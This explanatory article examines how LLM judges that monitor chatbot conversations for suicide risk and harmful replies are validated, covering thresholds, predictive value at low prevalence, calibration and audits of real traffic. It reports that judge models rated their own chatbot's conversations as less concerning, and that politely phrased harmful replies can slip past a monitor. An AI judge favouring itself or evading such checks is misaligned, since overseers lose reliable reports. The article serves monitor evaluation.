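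A score near the minimum doesn't guarantee that every reply was harmless. The researchers looked for conversations that continued after a reply scored 7 or more, and found two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus may have judged those replies acceptable in context, or the two judges may have disagreed. Turn scores and conversation scores can differ sharply in particular cases, despite their overall correlation of 0.87.

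### Whether the tests converge

The researchers argue that the judge is valid because several kinds of evidence agree. Its scores for turns are consistent with its scores for conversations, different judge models give similar scores, the judge detects deliberate changes in risk, and its scores correlate with clinicians' ratings. The researchers consider the remaining concerns about validity minimal, and during peer review they changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the manuscript.

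The argument has some force because the tests have different weaknesses. The separation test rules out differences between users as an explanation, but it doesn't show whether anyone besides the two models would call the high replies risky. The doctors' ratings help with this, although the doctors were given instructions that drew on similar ideas about what is harmful.

Agreement between models and across prompt wordings is strong, but it adds less because it is evidence only of reliability. Opus and GPT-5.2 had a rank correlation of 0.91 on the main gradient of risk, which shows that the result does not depend on one company's model. The researchers also reworded the rubric twice and had Opus score every conversation again. The ICC across the three versions was 0.96 for concerning behaviour, and it was the same across three versions of the judge's general instructions.

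The tests also evaluate different instruments. The AUC of 0.98 and the correlation of 0.49 apply to Sonnet and single exchanges. The ICC of 0.73 applies to whole conversations and comes from one rater who was not independent. "Clinically validated" is a fair description if it means that clinicians' ratings broadly support the judge's rankings, but too strong if it means that the judge can replace a psychiatrist in deciding whether a particular conversation is dangerous.

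The evidence is stronger for SIM-VAIL's main purpose, comparing chatbots. Each chatbot's average comes from 90 conversations, so much of the random error in individual scores cancels out. The rank correlation between Opus and GPT-5.2 was 0.96 for the chatbots' average scores across the dimensions.

Averaging does not remove a consistent bias towards one chatbot, however. The researchers had four of the audited models score conversations, including their own. On average, a model rated its own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok-4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. No model judged itself in SIM-VAIL's whole-conversation scores, because neither Opus nor GPT-5.2 was among the chatbots under test. Sonnet scored its own replies in the turn-by-turn analysis, though the article says that no analysis paired a model with itself. A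 bias of 0.21 points would make little difference there, but using Grok-4 as the judge could have made Grok-4, the most concerning chatbot in the study, look considerably safer.

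## From a good ranking to a usable flag

To act on a judge's scores, a safety team has to choose a threshold, apply it to real traffic, review the flagged conversations and respond to those that need it. The AUC does not depend on any of these steps, so it can be high even when one of them fails badly. In the Microsoft study, for example, detectors with similar results on labelled replies flagged very different shares of ordinary chats.

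### Thresholds that flag everyone

Mishra and colleagues used a common method to set their thresholds. They found the score that 90% of the risky sessions in a labelled benchmark set reached, then applied it to separate test sessions. One version of their classifier, which did not use the signals for disclosures and refusals, had an AUC of 1.000 on the 240 test sessions of the original CRA-Bench, but at its threshold it flagged all 120 harmless sessions.

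Both results are possible because this version gave every session a score close to 1. Suppose the risky sessions scored 0.9998 and the harmless ones 0.9996. The ranking would be perfect, but a threshold rounded down to 0.999 would flag every session.

A threshold set on one dataset can also fail on another. The simple score that reached an AUC of 0.9999 on CoSafe caught 90% of the risky conversations there at a threshold of just 0.018, on a scale from 0 to 1. That low threshold worked on CoSafe because its one-turn negatives scored almost zero, but it flagged all 120 ordinary multi-turn chats from ShareGPT.

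Two versions of the trained classifier had the same problem. Their AUCs on the human-written test set were 0.919 and 0.929, but with thresholds tuned on the five-risk edition of CRA-Bench, they flagged 80% and 100% of 1,000 ordinary ShareGPT chats.

### Setting the threshold on ordinary chats

Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold based on false alarms. They chose a threshold that kept flags on the ShareGPT chats below a fixed limit, then measured how many risky benchmark sessions still scored above the threshold. The second version in the table was trained with an extra penalty for relying on features specific to one type of risk.

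| Classifier | Threshold set on | Threshold | Ordinary chats flagged | Risky sessions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Benchmark | 0.509 | 80% | 90% |
| Second version | Benchmark | 0.476 | 100% | 90% |
| First version | Ordinary chats | 0.774 | At most 1% | 64% |
| Second version | Ordinary chats | 0.492 | 0% | 100% |

The first version now catches less than two-thirds of the risky sessions. That is disappointing, but more useful than the 90% it originally caught with too many false alarms to handle.

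There are two reasons to be cautious about the second version's seemingly ideal results. First, raising a threshold cannot catch more sessions, so the 90% in the first row is probably the target the researchers tuned for, not a measured result. Second, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 cut the share of ordinary chats flagged from 100% to zero, so all 1,000 chats must have scored within a band 0.016 wide. A slight shift in scores after an update could push them all back over the threshold.

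The researchers also measured the false-positive rate on the same chats they had used to set the threshold, so a fair estimate would need new chats. They had removed chats with unsafe keywords, so real traffic would probably produce more false alarms.

The sensitivity figures come from synthetic sessions and may not carry over either. On the human-written test set, the first version caught only 20.7% of the risky conversations at its benchmark threshold, which should have caught 90%, and flagged 1.8% of the harmless ones. Catching 90% would have required a lower threshold that flagged 16% of the harmless conversations.

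The harmless chats in that test also came from ShareGPT, yet the classifier flagged 1.8% of them and 80% of the earlier thousand. Length may explain much of the difference. Each session's score is the highest it reaches at any turn, so longer chats have more chances to cross the threshold. The chats in the human-written set all had three user turns, whereas Mishra and colleagues' larger ShareGPT sample included chats with up to 16.

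### Why rare risk makes most flags wrong

Even a threshold that behaves as intended can produce mostly false alarms when risk is rare. Precision, also called the positive predictive value (PPV), follows from Bayes' rule:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% of conversations are high-risk and that a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95. Out of 100,000 conversations, the judge would flag about 142 of the 150 that are high-risk and about 4,993 of the 99,850 that are not, so only 2.8% of its flags would be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of high-risk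 and low-risk conversations, 95% of the same judge's flags would be correct.

OpenAI's 0.15% is a share of users. The share of conversations is probably lower, since most users have more than one a week. OpenAI's figure for messages, which includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts, is 0.05%. Anthropic found severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, according to The Decoder. These estimates measure different things, but at either of the last two rates the judge's positive predictive value would be between 0.9% and 1.5%.

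The false-positive rate also depends on whether a company flags conversations or users. If it flags a user whenever any of ten conversations scores above the threshold, a false-positive rate of 5% per conversation becomes about 40% per user, assuming independent errors.

Prevalence estimates are uncertain. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Even if nobody were at risk, counting flags from a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would give an estimated prevalence of 0.1%.

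*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured predictive value on real traffic from Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The judge flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so 55% of its flags were correct.

Stamatis and colleagues attribute this moderate figure to a deliberately cautious threshold. The rarity of risk is at least as important. The same error rates would give a positive predictive value of 99% on a balanced set, but about 15% on a general chatbot with a prevalence of 0.15%. All these figures are rough, because the sensitivity of 100% comes from six conversations and has a 95% interval from 54% to 100%.

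A published positive predictive value applies only to the mix of cases in the test. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, report a positive predictive value of 87.5% for a filter that detects suicide risk, with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. The error counts imply that about 14% of their test cases were positive. If only 0.15% of cases were positive, the same filter's positive predictive value would be about 6%.

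### Measuring sensitivity where false alarms are rare

At a prevalence of 0.15%, a judge with 95% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate of about 0.14% for half of its flags to be correct. The table shows how much sensitivity the judge in the example loses as its threshold rises, assuming scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread. The judge's AUC is 0.99 in every row.

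| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | High-risk flagged, of 150 | Low-risk flagged, of 99,850 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 142 | 4,993 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 83% | 125 | 999 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 87 | 100 | 47% |

A team that can review about 200 conversations in every 100,000 would have to use the last row and miss 63 of the 150 people at risk. The most useful figure for that team is sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

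The partial AUC summarizes performance over a range of low false-positive rates. For this judge, the area under the ROC curve up to a false-positive rate of 1% is about 0.0073. Dividing by the width of the range, 0.01, gives an average sensitivity of 73%. A judge that scored at random would average 0.5%. The average depends less on the exact threshold than the sensitivity at a single point does, but it can mislead a team that already knows its false-positive limit. At a limit of 0.1%, this judge's sensitivity is 58%, well below the average.

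Either measure needs many low-risk conversations. With 200, the lowest false-positive rate a test can record above zero is 0.5%, which is one false alarm. If the judge flags none of 3,000, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.1%, by the same calculation as for missed cases. Estimating a rate near 0.1% takes more conversations. If the true rate is 0.1%, we would expect ten false alarms in 10,000, but a count of ten is compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its true value takes about 100,000.

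Experts don't have to read every conversation in a random sample of ordinary traffic. Nearly all of them are low-risk, so experts can read only the flagged ones and count the false alarms. At the threshold in the last row of the table, they would read about 190 conversations out of 100,000. This shortcut cannot measure sensitivity, because missed cases are among the conversations that nobody reads.

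### When high accuracy hides missed cases

Many studies report accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. Like the AUC, accuracy can be high for an instrument that misses many of the cases it is meant to find. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested ASTRA, a system that uses GPT-5 to check therapy conversations for eight kinds of problem. Three clinicians wrote the 100 test conversations, and other raters labelled them.

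The study reports only rates, but the counts in the table follow from them. The counts add up to 27 errors, which matches the reported average of 0.27 per conversation.

| Problem | Conversations with it | Missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: thoughts of self-harm | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| User: thoughts of harming others | 17 | 1 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
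| User: flirting | 16 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| User: misuse of the tool | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Chatbot: poor response to self-harm | 23 | 6 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Chatbot: poor response to harming others | 15 | 1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Chatbot: flirting | 17 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Chatbot: rude or inappropriate remarks | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

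ASTRA's accuracy was above 0.90 in every category. But it missed six of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to self-harm, possibly the most dangerous failure on the list. Its accuracy in that category was still 0.94 because it classified all 77 other conversations correctly.

The study's summary reports sensitivities from 0.55 to 1.00. The 0.55 is for conversations with rude or inappropriate remarks in the second half of the test, when ASTRA caught six of 11, compared with 11 of 14 in the first half. Between the halves, Szoke and colleagues revised the prompt only to cover harm to minors, so the drop may well be due to chance. With 11 cases, the 95% interval for the 0.55 is 0.23 to 0.83.

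Accuracy is even less informative in real traffic. At a prevalence of 0.15%, an instrument that never flags anything is 99.85% accurate, while the judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 is only 95% accurate.

A model that never flags anything can't score well on a balanced test set, but accuracy still doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven safety benchmarks into a set with about equal numbers of harmful and benign items. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the benign ones, which would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. OLMo-2-7B flagged just 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones.

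A small change to a judge's prompt can reduce missed conversations but increase false flags, or the reverse, much as a new threshold would. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error switched in four of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. A team should therefore recheck its threshold whenever it edits the prompt.

### Costs and calibrated probabilities

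Hu combines the two kinds of error into a single cost, where λ is how many times as bad a missed case is as a false alarm:

cost = (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate + prevalence × λ × miss rate

Hu compared six general-purpose models at prevalences from 1% to 50% and with λ at 1, 5 and 10. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest λ-weighted error in most combinations, and OLMo-2-7B had the lowest in five where harmful content was relatively rare. In all five, flagging nothing would have produced a lower error than OLMo did. At a prevalence of 1% and a λ of 10, for example, OLMo's error was 0.15, and flagging nothing would have given 0.10.

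At a prevalence of 0.15%, none of the six models would beat flagging nothing unless a miss was at least about 136 times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would put the ratio for suicide risk far higher. But a team that borrowed a ratio (λ) of 10 from a general moderation benchmark would conclude that it should turn its monitor off.

If a judge's scores were calibrated, meaning that about 5% of conversations given a 5% probability of risk were high-risk, the best threshold would follow from λ. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability of risk is above 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 200 gives a threshold of about 0.5%.

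The models Hu tested were badly calibrated. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence in their decisions but were right only 74% of the time. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant fitted on separate items. For Llama-3.1-8B, the constant was 9.0, which turns a 99% probability into about 62%.

The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, depending on the model. It left the items in the same order of confidence, and it changed no decisions because a probability above 50% stayed above 50%. Llama therefore still flagged 85% of benign items.

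Calibration on a balanced set does not carry over to traffic where risk is rare. On a balanced set, a well-calibrated score of 95% means the odds that a conversation is high-risk are 19 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the odds before reading the conversation are about 1 to 666, rather than the balanced set's 1 to 1. Multiplying 19 to 1 by 1 to 666 gives odds of 19 to 666, or a probability of 2.8%. The team has to make this adjustment before it applies the cost rule. The adjustment assumes that high-risk and low-risk conversations in traffic each resemble those in the test.

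### Reviewing flags and responding to them

False alarms determine how much work reviewers have. If each flag takes two minutes to read, the 5,135 flags in the first row of the earlier threshold table take 171 hours, and the 187 in the last row take about six. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise 90% of the true cases that reach them, a judge with 95% sensitivity gives the whole process a sensitivity of about 86%.

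Stamatis and colleagues' audit of Ash shows how a threshold changes that work. The judge read each conversation four times. In a sample of 10,000 conversations from September 2025, the researchers counted a conversation as flagged if the judge flagged it at least once. Clinicians read the 276 flagged conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45. For another 10,000 from December, the researchers required at least three flags. Clinicians then had 68 to read and confirmed 35. The samples come from different months, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference.

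In the September sample, the stricter rule would still have caught the three confirmed conversations in which Ash had not provided crisis resources. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and the judge had flagged each at least three times. Ash had provided crisis resources in the other 77 of the 80 conversations confirmed across both months, even though its classifier had missed them. Whether a missed flag leaves a user without help therefore depends on the rest of the system.

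Reviewers can also look at the cases a model is least sure about. When Hu simulated sending the least confident half of decisions to people, the average error rate among the remaining decisions fell from 26% to 15%. The benefit was smallest for OLMo-2-7B, whose confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. A company with millions of conversations could send only a tiny fraction for review, so the order of the most doubtful cases would matter even more.

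The last step is responding to the flag. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate someone for OpenAI to notify if the user may be at serious risk of self-harm. When an automated system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send a message. OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. Human review protects the contact from many false alarms, but the user has already seen the warning, so false positives still affect users.

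The delivery of alerts can also fail. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, in The Indian Express, the non-profit Common Sense Media tested more than a dozen accounts and found that ChatGPT for Teens often alerted parents late or not at all about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that parental controls can take hours to become active and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to be active. A detector's AUC could not settle this dispute, because it does not measure whether alerts reach parents.

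### Comparing chatbots tolerates more error

A judge that is too inaccurate to flag individual conversations may still be good enough to compare chatbots. Suppose one chatbot responds harmfully in 10% of test conversations and another in 20%. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 will flag about 14% of the first chatbot's conversations and 23% of the second's. The measured gap is about 9 percentage points instead of 10, but the order is right. About 290 conversations per chatbot give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

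This works because harm is common in the test conversations. If the two chatbots' true rates of harm were 0.1% and 0.2%, as they might be in ordinary traffic, the judge would flag 5.09% and 5.18% of their conversations. Detecting that difference would take more than 900,000 conversations per chatbot, even though one chatbot's true rate is twice the other's.

The comparison also assumes that the judge makes the same errors with both chatbots. If the worse chatbot phrased its harmful replies so politely that the judge caught only 45% of them, its flag rate would fall from 23% to 13%, and it would appear safer than the other.

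## Designs that test more than separation

Once a judge separates blatant cases almost perfectly, researchers learn little from testing it on more of them. They can learn more by grading the severity of the conversations, sampling real traffic, or following what happens to users. Each is more expensive than asking a model for another hundred extreme replies, mostly because people have to do more of the work.

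### Graded risk in the VERA-MH validation

Bentley and colleagues tested VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three language models played ten user profiles, each in conversations with three chatbots. The profiles covered four levels of suicide risk:

- none
- low: passive thoughts only, such as believing one would be better off dead
- high: active suicidal thoughts, but no concrete plan or clear intent to act soon
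- immediate: a plan, access to the method and intent to act within about a day

The judge assesses whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. It rates each of these five dimensions as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation the same way, producing 1,350 ratings.

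Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between GPT-4o, the main judge, and the clinicians' majority rating. The higher figure doesn't mean that the judge was more reliable than a clinician, because a majority rating contains less random error than one person's. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians on 232 of 1,350 pairs of ratings. The clinicians disagreed with each other on 229 of 1,350, so the judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other.

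In 61 of the 1,350 pairs (4.5%), the judge gave one of the two milder ratings where a clinician saw high potential for harm. In 53 (3.9%), it made the opposite error. These percentages look small partly because most ratings did not involve serious harm. Clinicians gave the most severe rating 322 times, and the judge under-rated 61 of those (19%).

Of the four models tested as the judge, the one that agreed most with the clinicians overall was not the best at finding harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement, with an alpha of 0.82, but missed 24 of the 106 cases that most of the clinicians rated highly harmful. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and missed 16. The difference may be due to chance, but a team that wants to catch harmful replies should compare sensitivities as well as alphas.

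A good overall figure can also hide a specific weakness. In 10% of their ratings on the dimension covering the limits of an AI, clinicians found that the chatbot had diagnosed the user with a mental health condition. GPT-4o found this in one conversation out of 90. The study's preprint, *VERA-MH*, reports that GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians' majority on that dimension was only 0.56, compared with 0.74 among the clinicians.

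In the preprint, alpha for the judge's agreement with the majority was 0.90 when user risk was immediate, 0.77 when it was high, 0.83 when it was low and 0.33 when there was none. The final paper, which groups conversations by the risk clinicians saw in them, also found stronger agreement when risk was imminent and when users disclosed it openly. A test that used only users in obvious, immediate danger would therefore have overstated the judge's overall agreement with the majority.

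The low figure for users without risk is harder to interpret. It comes from nine conversations, all with the same user profile, and most of the ratings were probably "not relevant". When most ratings fall in one category, alpha can be low even if raters mostly agree, because they would often agree by chance. For example, if two raters choosing between two categories each pick the same one 90% of the time and agree on eight ratings in nine, alpha is only 0.38.

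Clinicians had to read 270 transcripts for this study, after three rounds of practice on 40 other conversations. Six counsellors and therapists began the training, but only the four whose ratings best matched an expert's joined the study, along with two psychologists. Raters chosen less strictly may agree less. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses and disagreed too often.

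### Neighbouring levels and the size of errors

With graded conversations, researchers can calculate a separate AUC for each pair of levels. Suppose a judge of user risk has an AUC of 0.92 between none and low, 0.58 between low and high, and 0.90 between high and immediate. If scores at each level follow normal distributions with the same spread, the judge's AUC is 0.998 for immediate against none and 0.86 for the top two levels against the bottom two. The 0.86 still looks respectable, but the judge is barely better than guessing at separating low risk from high, which matters if reviewers are supposed to see users at high risk and not those at low risk.

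The AUC needs a single correct level for each conversation. When the aim is to compare a judge's ratings with a clinician's on the same scale, a common choice is weighted kappa, which takes the size of each error into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the usual version, each disagreement counts as the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one.

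Suppose clinicians rate 40 replies as best practice, 20 as suboptimal and 40 as having high potential for harm. Judges A and B each use the three ratings as often as the clinicians do, and each disagrees with the clinicians on 20 replies. A's errors are all one level off, while B's all confuse best practice with high potential for harm. Ordinary kappa, which ignores the size of errors, is 0.69 for both. Weighted kappa, with quadratic weights, is 0.88 for A and 0.50 for B.

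Large errors were common in the VERA-MH study. In 46 of the judge's 53 over-ratings, the clinician had chosen "best practice" and the judge had chosen the worst rating. The clinicians' most common disagreement with each other was also between the best and worst ratings. The rubric probably contributes to this, because one serious fault gives a conversation the worst rating, however good the rest is. A full table of paired ratings would show such a pattern, but a single coefficient can't.

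### Auditing 20,000 real conversations

Simulated users disclose risk only in ways that a person or model came up with for the test. One user of the mental-health chatbot Ash disclosed it in a way that few test authors would have come up with, using an invented code of shapes, symbols and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier did not react, but the chatbot itself recognised the code and provided crisis resources.

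In the audit of Ash described in the previous section, Stamatis and colleagues drew 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them for research. The judge flagged 800 of them, 576 in September and 224 in December. The researchers had tightened the flagging rule for December because the September rule gave the clinicians more to read than they could keep up with. Ash's classifier had already detected 456 of the 800. Two psychologists read each of the remaining 344, and a third settled disagreements.

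Stamatis and colleagues report the three conversations without crisis resources as a 0.38% failure rate, dividing by the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. However, the 800 include false alarms and the 456 conversations that the psychologists did not review. Three is 3.75% of the 80 conversations in which the psychologists confirmed risk.

The researchers drew a random sample of 600 conversations from all 20,000, including the 19,200 below the flagging thresholds that neither percentage covers. Clinicians read the sample without seeing the judge's or classifier's decisions. They found risk in six conversations, and Ash had provided crisis resources in all six.

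### What no failures in 600 can establish

The earlier shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of cases is called the rule of three. With no failures in 600 conversations, it gives an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate.

If a random sample of 600 conversations contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5% of all conversations, most of which involve no risk and so could not have been failures. Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations are high-risk and that its safeguards fail in every one. A random sample of 600 would still contain no failures about 5% of the time, so the bound is compatible with missing nearly every person at risk. If only 0.15% of conversations were high-risk, the chance of seeing no failures would be 41%.

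The Ash sample is more informative than this because it contained six people at risk, all of whom received crisis resources. By the calculation used earlier for perfect results, six successes out of six give an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate among people at risk. Bringing that bound below 10% would require 29 high-risk conversations without a failure. Finding 29 in a random sample would mean reading about 2,900 conversations if 1% are high-risk, as on Ash, or about 19,000 if 0.15% are.

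Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size might not include rare kinds of failure. They estimate that the full 20,000 conversations contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. They get the higher figure by dividing the three known failures by 54%, the lower limit of the interval for the judge's sensitivity. This assumes that Ash provided crisis resources as reliably in conversations that the judge missed as in those it flagged. Both the judge and Ash could easily miss a veiled disclosure, in which case the true number would be higher.

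### Sampling by score

Clinicians who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on ordinary conversations. They can find many more high-risk conversations by reading a larger share of the conversations with high classifier scores. They then weight each conversation they read by the number of conversations it represents. The invented example below has 100,000 conversations and a threshold of 8.

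| Judge's score | Conversations | Read | Found high-risk | Weight of each | Estimated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| 4–7 | 9,000 | 400 | 8 | 22.5 | 180 |
| 1–3 | 90,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The clinicians read 3,600 conversations and find 68 that are high-risk, whereas a random sample of the same size would contain about 17. The weighted estimate of the total is 480 high-risk conversations. The judge flags 300 of them, so its estimated sensitivity is 63%. Without the weights, it would appear to catch 60 of 68, or 88%.

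The estimate is still imprecise because the misses are few and each has a large weight. The clinicians found eight high-risk conversations in the middle group, which is compatible with a true total there of about 80 to 355. That uncertainty alone would put the sensitivity between 46% and 79%. They found none in the bottom group, which by the rule of three is compatible with up to 90 there. If they had read only 200 conversations from that group, the limit would have been 1,350, and the judge's sensitivity could have been as low as 16%.

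Most of the conversations that clinicians read therefore still have to be ones the judge scores as low-risk. A second instrument that works differently, such as a classifier trained on real disclosures, can make this reading more efficient. Clinicians can read a larger share of the low-scoring conversations that the second instrument flags, as long as they also sample those that neither instrument flags.

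### Checking scores against what happens afterwards

The most direct test of a risk score is whether it predicts what happens to people. Clinicians' ratings are less direct because they are judgments about a transcript, and a conversation that seems alarming may do no harm.

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that outcome data are valuable but easy to misread. It examines sales conversations on a Chinese matchmaking platform whose agents sell a service to parents of unmarried adults. In a pilot, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15 conversations from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The ten conversations with an AI agent averaged 2.62 and the five with human agents averaged 2.47, but the AI agent had made no sales.

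The judge seemed to rate the worse seller higher, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had taken the human conversations from completed transactions and chosen the AI ones for high engagement. They then scored 60 conversations, all with human agents, of which 25 had led to a sale. Those 25 averaged 2.82, against 2.46 for the other 35. The correlation between score and sale was 0.27, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66.

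The overall score predicted sales less well than some of its parts. Finding out what the customer needed had a correlation of 0.37 with sales, and good pacing had 0.35. Remembering earlier parts of the conversation had a correlation of only 0.02, so including it weakened the overall score. When the researchers doubled the weight of pacing and dropped memory, among other changes, the overall correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35. They had developed those weights on the pilot, so the improvement is not simply a result of fitting the weights to the 60 conversations.

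Chen and colleagues attribute the weak prediction to the rubric rather than the judge's accuracy. They had no human scores to compare with the judge's, so they can't rule out that the judge rated memory inaccurately. They also note that willing buyers may make an agent's pacing look good. A risk score could predict later harm for a similar reason, if people who are already in a worse state have conversations that read worse.

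A mental-health rubric could have the same weakness as the sales rubric, with some items predicting harm and others only describing replies that experts dislike. Telling them apart would require outcome data, which are hard to get.

Companies seldom learn what happened to a user, since someone who has been harmed may stop writing. Serious outcomes are also rare. If one user in 1,000 came to serious harm in a given month, and high-scoring replies doubled that risk, researchers would need about 23,500 users who received such replies and 23,500 who did not, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for differences between the two groups before the conversations began. Randomly assigning people to a harmful chatbot would solve that problem but would be unethical.

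Acting on the scores makes them harder to validate. If reviewers contact everyone the judge flags and their help works, flagged users may end up no worse off than unflagged users, and the scores will seem to have had no predictive value. But withholding help to get cleaner data is not acceptable.

A more feasible study would ask consenting users to complete a short symptom questionnaire before they start using a chatbot and again some weeks later. Researchers could then test whether the judge's scores predict a change in users' symptoms after adjusting for their initial symptoms. Such a study would take months and would mostly detect milder harm. The people who are doing worst may be the least likely to answer the second questionnaire.

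### A validation plan for one judge

Suppose a company wants a judge to score users' suicide risk from 1 to 10 and send conversations to human reviewers. The company counts the high and immediate levels defined above as high-risk, and its reviewers can read 1,000 flagged conversations out of every 100,000 conversations. The sizes suggested below are for this case, and other teams would need to adapt them.

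1. **Write the graded set.** Clinicians write 120 scenarios, each in four versions, one for each level of risk. The versions share a topic and are of similar length. In half of the scenarios the user discloses risk openly, and in the other half only indirectly. Some of the no-risk versions mention death or suicide for harmless reasons. Three other clinicians, who have not seen the judge's rubric, rate the risk in every conversation, and the middle rating becomes its label. The team then checks the set for surface cues.

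2. **Develop the judge on 20 scenarios.** The team revises the prompt using only these 80 conversations. If the AUC for immediate against no risk stays below 0.90 even here, the team stops before paying for any more reading.

3. **Fix the threshold.** The team runs the finished judge on 20,000 conversations from one month and chooses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. Nobody has to read these conversations, because almost all are low-risk and the share flagged is therefore close to the highest possible false-positive rate. If whole-number scores are too coarse to get near 1%, the team can average several runs. It records the threshold, the figures it will report and the results it would consider good enough.

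4. **Run the test.** The judge scores the other 100 scenarios and 100,000 conversations from a later month. Clinicians who can't see the scores read 3,600 of the real conversations, sampled by score as in the earlier table. A second clinician reads every conversation that the first considers high-risk, along with a sample of the rest.

The first readings take about 240 hours, half for the graded set and half for the real conversations, assuming five minutes per reading of a graded conversation and two per reading of a real one. With about 100 conversations at each level, an AUC of 0.76 between neighbouring levels has a standard error of about 0.03. Because the four versions of a scenario are related, the team should resample whole scenarios when it calculates confidence intervals.

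The team would then report these figures:

| Figure | Source | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores at each level, with the shares scoring 1 and 10 | Graded set | Nearly all high and immediate cases score 10 |
| AUC for levels one, two and three steps apart | Graded set | 0.99 at three steps, but 0.60 between low and high |
| AUC by topic and by open or indirect disclosure | Graded set | Good results only for open disclosure |
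| Sensitivity and false-positive rate at the fixed threshold, with intervals | Real traffic | Sensitivity far below that on the graded set |
| Weighted kappa between clinicians, and between the judge and each clinician | Graded set | The judge agrees with clinicians much less than they agree with each other |
| Number of conversations without a score | Both | Most refusals involve immediate risk |

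If the false-positive rate in the later month differs from the planned rate, the team should first report sensitivity at the fixed threshold. It can also report sensitivity at the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, but it should say that it chose this threshold after seeing the results.

The team also has to decide what to do when the judge changes. *VERA-MH* describes a current version that has 100 user profiles instead of ten and recommends conversations of up to 30 turns, whereas the validation study stopped at 20. It still relies on that earlier study for evidence of agreement with clinicians. A company that keeps its graded set can test a revised judge on it with little extra work, because the clinicians' labels remain usable. If it revises the prompt in response to those results, it should write some new scenarios before the next test, because the old ones have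 now been used in development.
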